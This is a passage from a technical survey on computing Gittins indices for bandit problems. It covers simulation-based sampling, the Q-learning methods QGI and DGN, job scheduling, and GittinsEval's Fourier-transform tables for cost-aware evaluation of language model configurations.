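Baas and colleagues tested the method at γ = 0.8 on 36 beta beliefs with a lookahead of 35 pulls and on 14 normal beliefs with a lookahead of 39 pulls. They used calibration for the reference values.

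| Method | Average overestimate, 36 beta beliefs | Time | Average overestimate, 14 normal beliefs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.0028 | 7 min | 0.0125 | 2 h |
| K = 2, 1 continuation | 0.0021 | 1.8 h | 0.0087 | 6 h |
| K = 2, 5 continuations | 0.0006 | 4 h | 0.0044 | 21 h |
| K = 3, 1 continuation | 0.0014 | 18 h | 0.0073 | 6 days |
| Extrapolated from K = 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 20 h | 0.0017 | 6.5 days |
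| Calibration | reference | 1.4 s | reference | 3 h |

Adding continuations reduces the error faster than raising K. With K = 2 and five continuations, the beta estimates are more than twice as accurate as with K = 3 and one continuation, and they take less than a quarter of the time. Extrapolating to infinite K works well because the error falls roughly as 1/(K + 1), but it requires all three runs.

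The relative overestimate is largest for arms with poor records. With K = 1, the estimate for Beta(1, 6) is 0.191, while the index is 0.183. Errors are larger for normal arms, and Baas and colleagues suggest this is because continuous rewards make the simulated paths more variable.

Sampling is hundreds of times slower than calibration for success-or-failure arms. For normal arms, the two took similar times only because this calibration program needed about 13 minutes per index, compared with 12 seconds for Edwards's program, described earlier. There is little reason to use sampling for these arms, but the tests show how accurate it is where the answer is known.

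### An arm that calibration cannot handle

Baas and colleagues also tried a problem with no known index. Each of three arms has an unknown overall mean, and each outcome belongs to one of three groups that raise or lower it by an unknown amount. The variances of the group effects and the noise are also unknown, making six unknowns per arm. The program represents the belief about them by 100 weighted samples, which it updates after every outcome.

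This takes so much computation that the index calculation had to be crude. It used K = 1, a lookahead of 25 pulls, one path per estimate, 100 search steps, and only three samples to represent each future belief. Even so, 2,500 simulated games of 300 rounds took about ten days on 32 processor cores.

The index, tuned to γ = 0.8, earned more discounted reward than Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB. The margin was about 1 when rewards were discounted at 0.8, 2 at 0.9 and 4 at 0.99, with a noise standard deviation of about 1. The index rule chose the best arm 60% of the time early on, but the other two methods ended with higher rates. They explore more because they are designed to minimize undiscounted regret, so their lower discounted reward is not surprising.

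A fairer test would include other rules that use the discount factor and are quick to compute. Baas and colleagues write that they know of no other Bayesian policies tuned to a specific discount factor, but OGI(1) is one. A player with samples from the belief can compute it easily. The expected shortfall E[(λ − R)⁺] becomes an average over the samples, and for the derivative, Newton's method needs only the share of samples below λ. It is an open question whether many hours of simulation would produce a better policy than OGI(1).

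In the simulation, each arm has its own sequence of groups, which moves on only when the player pulls that arm. In a real trial, the next patient belongs to the same group whichever treatment they receive, so every arm's expected reward changes in every round and the index theorem no longer applies.

### Learning the index from experience

Sampling requires a simulator, but sometimes the player can see an arm's state without knowing how likely the arm is to move from that state to another. A scheduler, for example, knows how long a computing job has been running but not the chance that it will finish in the next second.

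Michael Duff's 1995 method for this case uses Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state and moves it a little towards the value implied by each new observation. Duff applied it to the reset formulation of Katehakis and Veinott, in which the player may return the arm to a chosen state x at any time. If the arm moves from s to s′, the player learns what continuing from s leads to for every choice of x, and what resetting from any state leads to when x is s. For an arm with n states, one pull therefore allows 2n updates to a table of 2n² estimates.

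Dhankhar, Mishra and Bodas (2024), in *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index*, halve the table by using the retirement option instead. Their algorithm, QGI, stores a lump sum M_x for every state x, which is its estimate of the retirement payment that makes the player indifferent in x. It also stores Q_x(s), the value of continuing from s when the player can retire on M_x at any time. When a pull moves the arm from s to s′ and pays r, QGI makes two updates for every x:

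Q_x(s) ← (1 − α) · Q_x(s) + α · (r + γ · max{Q_x(s′), M_x})

M_x ← M_x + β · (Q_x(x) − M_x).

Retiring is worth M_x in every state, so its values don't need a table. The second update stops changing M_x when continuing from x is worth exactly M_x, and the index is then (1 − γ)M_x. The learning rate β must become much smaller than α so that the values in Q_x can settle before M_x changes. For ten different arms with 100 states each, QGI stores 101,000 numbers and Duff's method stores 200,000.

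Dhankhar and colleagues prove that QGI converges to the exact indices if both learning rates, α and β, shrink suitably and β shrinks faster. The theorem gives no bound on the error after a finite number of pulls. It also doesn't cover their scheduling experiments, which use constant rates such as α = 0.6.

Their first test has five identical arms with five states. A pull returns the arm to state 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves it one state further, up to state 4. The reward in state s is 0.9^(s+1), and at γ = 0.9 the indices are 0.900, 0.834, 0.789, 0.763 and 0.736. They tried 4,200 combinations of learning-rate settings. QGI came within 0.02 of all five indices in 227 of them, compared with 9 for QWI, which learns the Whittle index. QGI is less sensitive to the settings, but it still missed this target in about 95% of them. Errors of up to 0.02 can also reverse the order of the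 last two states, whose indices differ by 0.026.

### Neural networks and job scheduling

DGN, the neural version of QGI, replaces the table of values with a network that has three hidden layers and takes s and x as inputs. On five arms with 50 states and random transition probabilities, it took 191 seconds for 5,000 steps, a third of the time the neural version of QWI took. Its learned values also converged more smoothly.

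DGN keeps a separate M_x for every state and loops over all the states in training, although using a network usually lets a program avoid listing them. Its network saves memory on the value table but doesn't make the method usable for continuous states.

Dhankhar and colleagues then tested both algorithms on a scheduling problem. One server must process a batch of jobs with unknown running times, and it can switch between them at any time. The aim is to minimize the sum of the jobs' completion times. Each job is an arm whose state is its age, the amount of service it has received, and it gives a reward of 1 on completion. With nine jobs, 50 possible ages and a chance of finishing that rises with age, QGI's values were closest to the exact ones and DGN chose the wrong job least often. Both did better than Duff's method.

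QGI's smaller table saved little time. In the nine-job test, QGI took 28.6 seconds and Duff's method took 29.5, while DGN took 580, about twenty times as long as QGI. In a test with 150 ages, QGI took 2,109 seconds and Duff's method took 2,143.

These comparisons omit the obvious alternative of estimating the unknown probabilities and then computing the index from them. For scheduling, Scully and Terenin give a formula that divides a job's expected further service up to each possible deadline by the chance that the job finishes by then. The server should work on the job whose lowest ratio is smallest. If half of all jobs take one minute and half take ten, a new job's best deadline is one minute, with a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, while an unfinished job that has already run for a minute has a ratio of 9, so the server should give every new job a minute before finishing any long one. A scheduler that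 has recorded a few hundred running times could estimate these ratios directly. For a general arm with 50 states, the fastest known cubic algorithm needs about 83,000 operations once the player has estimated the transition probabilities by counting.

Learning algorithms are more useful where such counts are hard to collect or store. They are of little use for the learning arms in the rest of this field, because the player already knows the probabilities of moving between beliefs. A table for the 5,151 beliefs reachable within 100 pulls of a success-or-failure arm would also need about 26.5 million entries.

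### One stored number per stage

When the belief is normal and the noise is known, the shift property makes tables very small. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* uses this in GittinsEval, a system that searches for the best combination of language model, prompt and settings. Each pull runs one combination on a batch of test questions.

GittinsEval uses an undiscounted index. Each batch has a cost c, and the only reward is the score of the configuration that the player finally recommends. The size of the test limits the number of batches to H.

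Let x be the difference between the belief's mean and the best alternative. After the last batch, the option to choose this configuration is worth max(x, 0). Before that, another batch is worth

q(x) = −c + E[W(x + Z)],

where W is the value at the next stage and Z is the random shift in the mean. The player continues if q(x) is positive. At each stage n there is one value r_n at which q is zero, and the index is

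index = posterior mean − r_n.

The root r_n is usually negative, so the index is above the mean. Suppose the player's belief about a new configuration is N(0.5, 0.04) and the player can test it on only one batch of eight questions. This is a Pandora's box problem. With GittinsEval's default noise and a cost of 0.0008 per batch, the index is 0.825, and at ten times that cost it is 0.683.

The roots depend on the cost, the prior variance, the noise and the stage, but not on the test results. The GSM8K test, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,000 questions, or 125 batches of eight. Its 122 configurations have only six different prices, so the whole search needs only 750 stored roots, one for each price and batch. During play, the program subtracts one of these roots from the current mean.

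### How Fourier transforms fill the table

The backward recursion averages W over all shifts at every point of a grid. With P grid points, a direct calculation takes P² multiplications per stage, or HP² over H stages. The weight on each term depends only on the distance between two grid points, so the sum is a convolution. A fast Fourier transform computes all P sums together, which reduces the total work to order HP log P.

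GittinsEval approximates W by straight lines between grid points. This makes W a sum of functions with one kink each, and the average of each after a normal shift has an exact formula, the expected improvement. The calculation therefore does not round the shift to the grid. Rounding makes Edwards's index slightly too high.

Some error remains because straight lines between points of a convex function lie above it, which raises the index a little. The program also takes r_n to be the first grid point at which continuing is worthwhile, which lowers the index by at most one grid spacing. The experiments use 1,025 grid points, so the spacing would be about 0.002 if they covered differences in accuracy from −1 to 1.

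The transforms have length 4,096 because shorter ones would mix up the two ends of the grid. A direct calculation needs about 1.05 million multiplications per stage, while three transforms take roughly 150,000 steps. The saving at this size is about sevenfold, much less than the factor of 100 that comparing P² with P log P suggests.

A complete run of GittinsEval took about as long as one of UCB-E, a simple confidence-bound rule, and much less time than a method that fits a low-rank model to the scores. These times include loading the data and building the tables but not the language models' own computation, so the tables are not a practical obstacle.

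The search usually came close to the best configuration for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything. The better-performing version chose its prior using average scores from the same test data, which a new user would not have. The optimality theorem covers exact roots and requires the player to finish testing a configuration before recommending it, while the experiments use gridded roots and allow earlier recommendations. The fixed roots depend on a fixed noise level, so GittinsEval assumes the largest possible variance, 0.25, for every right-or-wrong answer, although the true variance is 0.16 for a configuration that is right 20% of the time.

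The same calculation would also work for the discounted index of a normal arm. It would add x to each stage's value, multiply the average of W by γ, and start from the truncated end value max(x, 0)/(1 − γ). Because x covers every payment λ at once, a single backward pass would give the index at every level of evidence, with no search for λ. A thousand stages on this grid would take about 150 million steps, which should run in around a second. Arms with many observations would need a finer grid, because their index is very close to the mean.

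### Requirements and limits

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A simulator of future beliefs | An interval for the exact index, which narrows with more computation | Useful accuracy takes hours, and guaranteed accuracy is unaffordable |
| QGI | Repeated visits to every state of a finite arm | Convergence with suitable learning rates | No error bound for a finite number of pulls |
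| DGN | The same, and a trained network | No convergence theorem | Still loops over all states |
| Fourier-transform table | Normal beliefs and known noise | Work of order HP log P, and constant time per lookup | Needs the shift property |

Of these methods, only sampling can handle a belief with no compact description. For normal arms, a precomputed table is better than sampling in every respect.

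### Too many dimensions for a grid

Scully and Terenin see the key challenge with continuous states as having too many dimensions for a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, a one-dimensional belief needs 100 points, a two-dimensional belief needs 10,000, and a six-dimensional belief needs a trillion. A Fourier transform speeds up the work on each grid but does not reduce the number of points. Sampling does not need a grid, but it requires computing a new belief at each step of every simulated path, and the number of paths multiplies with every extra term.

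Scully and Terenin suspect that better methods are possible, because the one-arm problem is much simpler than a general decision problem. The player has only two actions, and the value of retiring is the same in every state. General-purpose approximation methods do not use this structure, and few methods designed to use it exist yet. Any such method would have to estimate the value of continuing without dividing the state space into cells, and for enough values of λ to find the one at which the player is indifferent between continuing and retiring.
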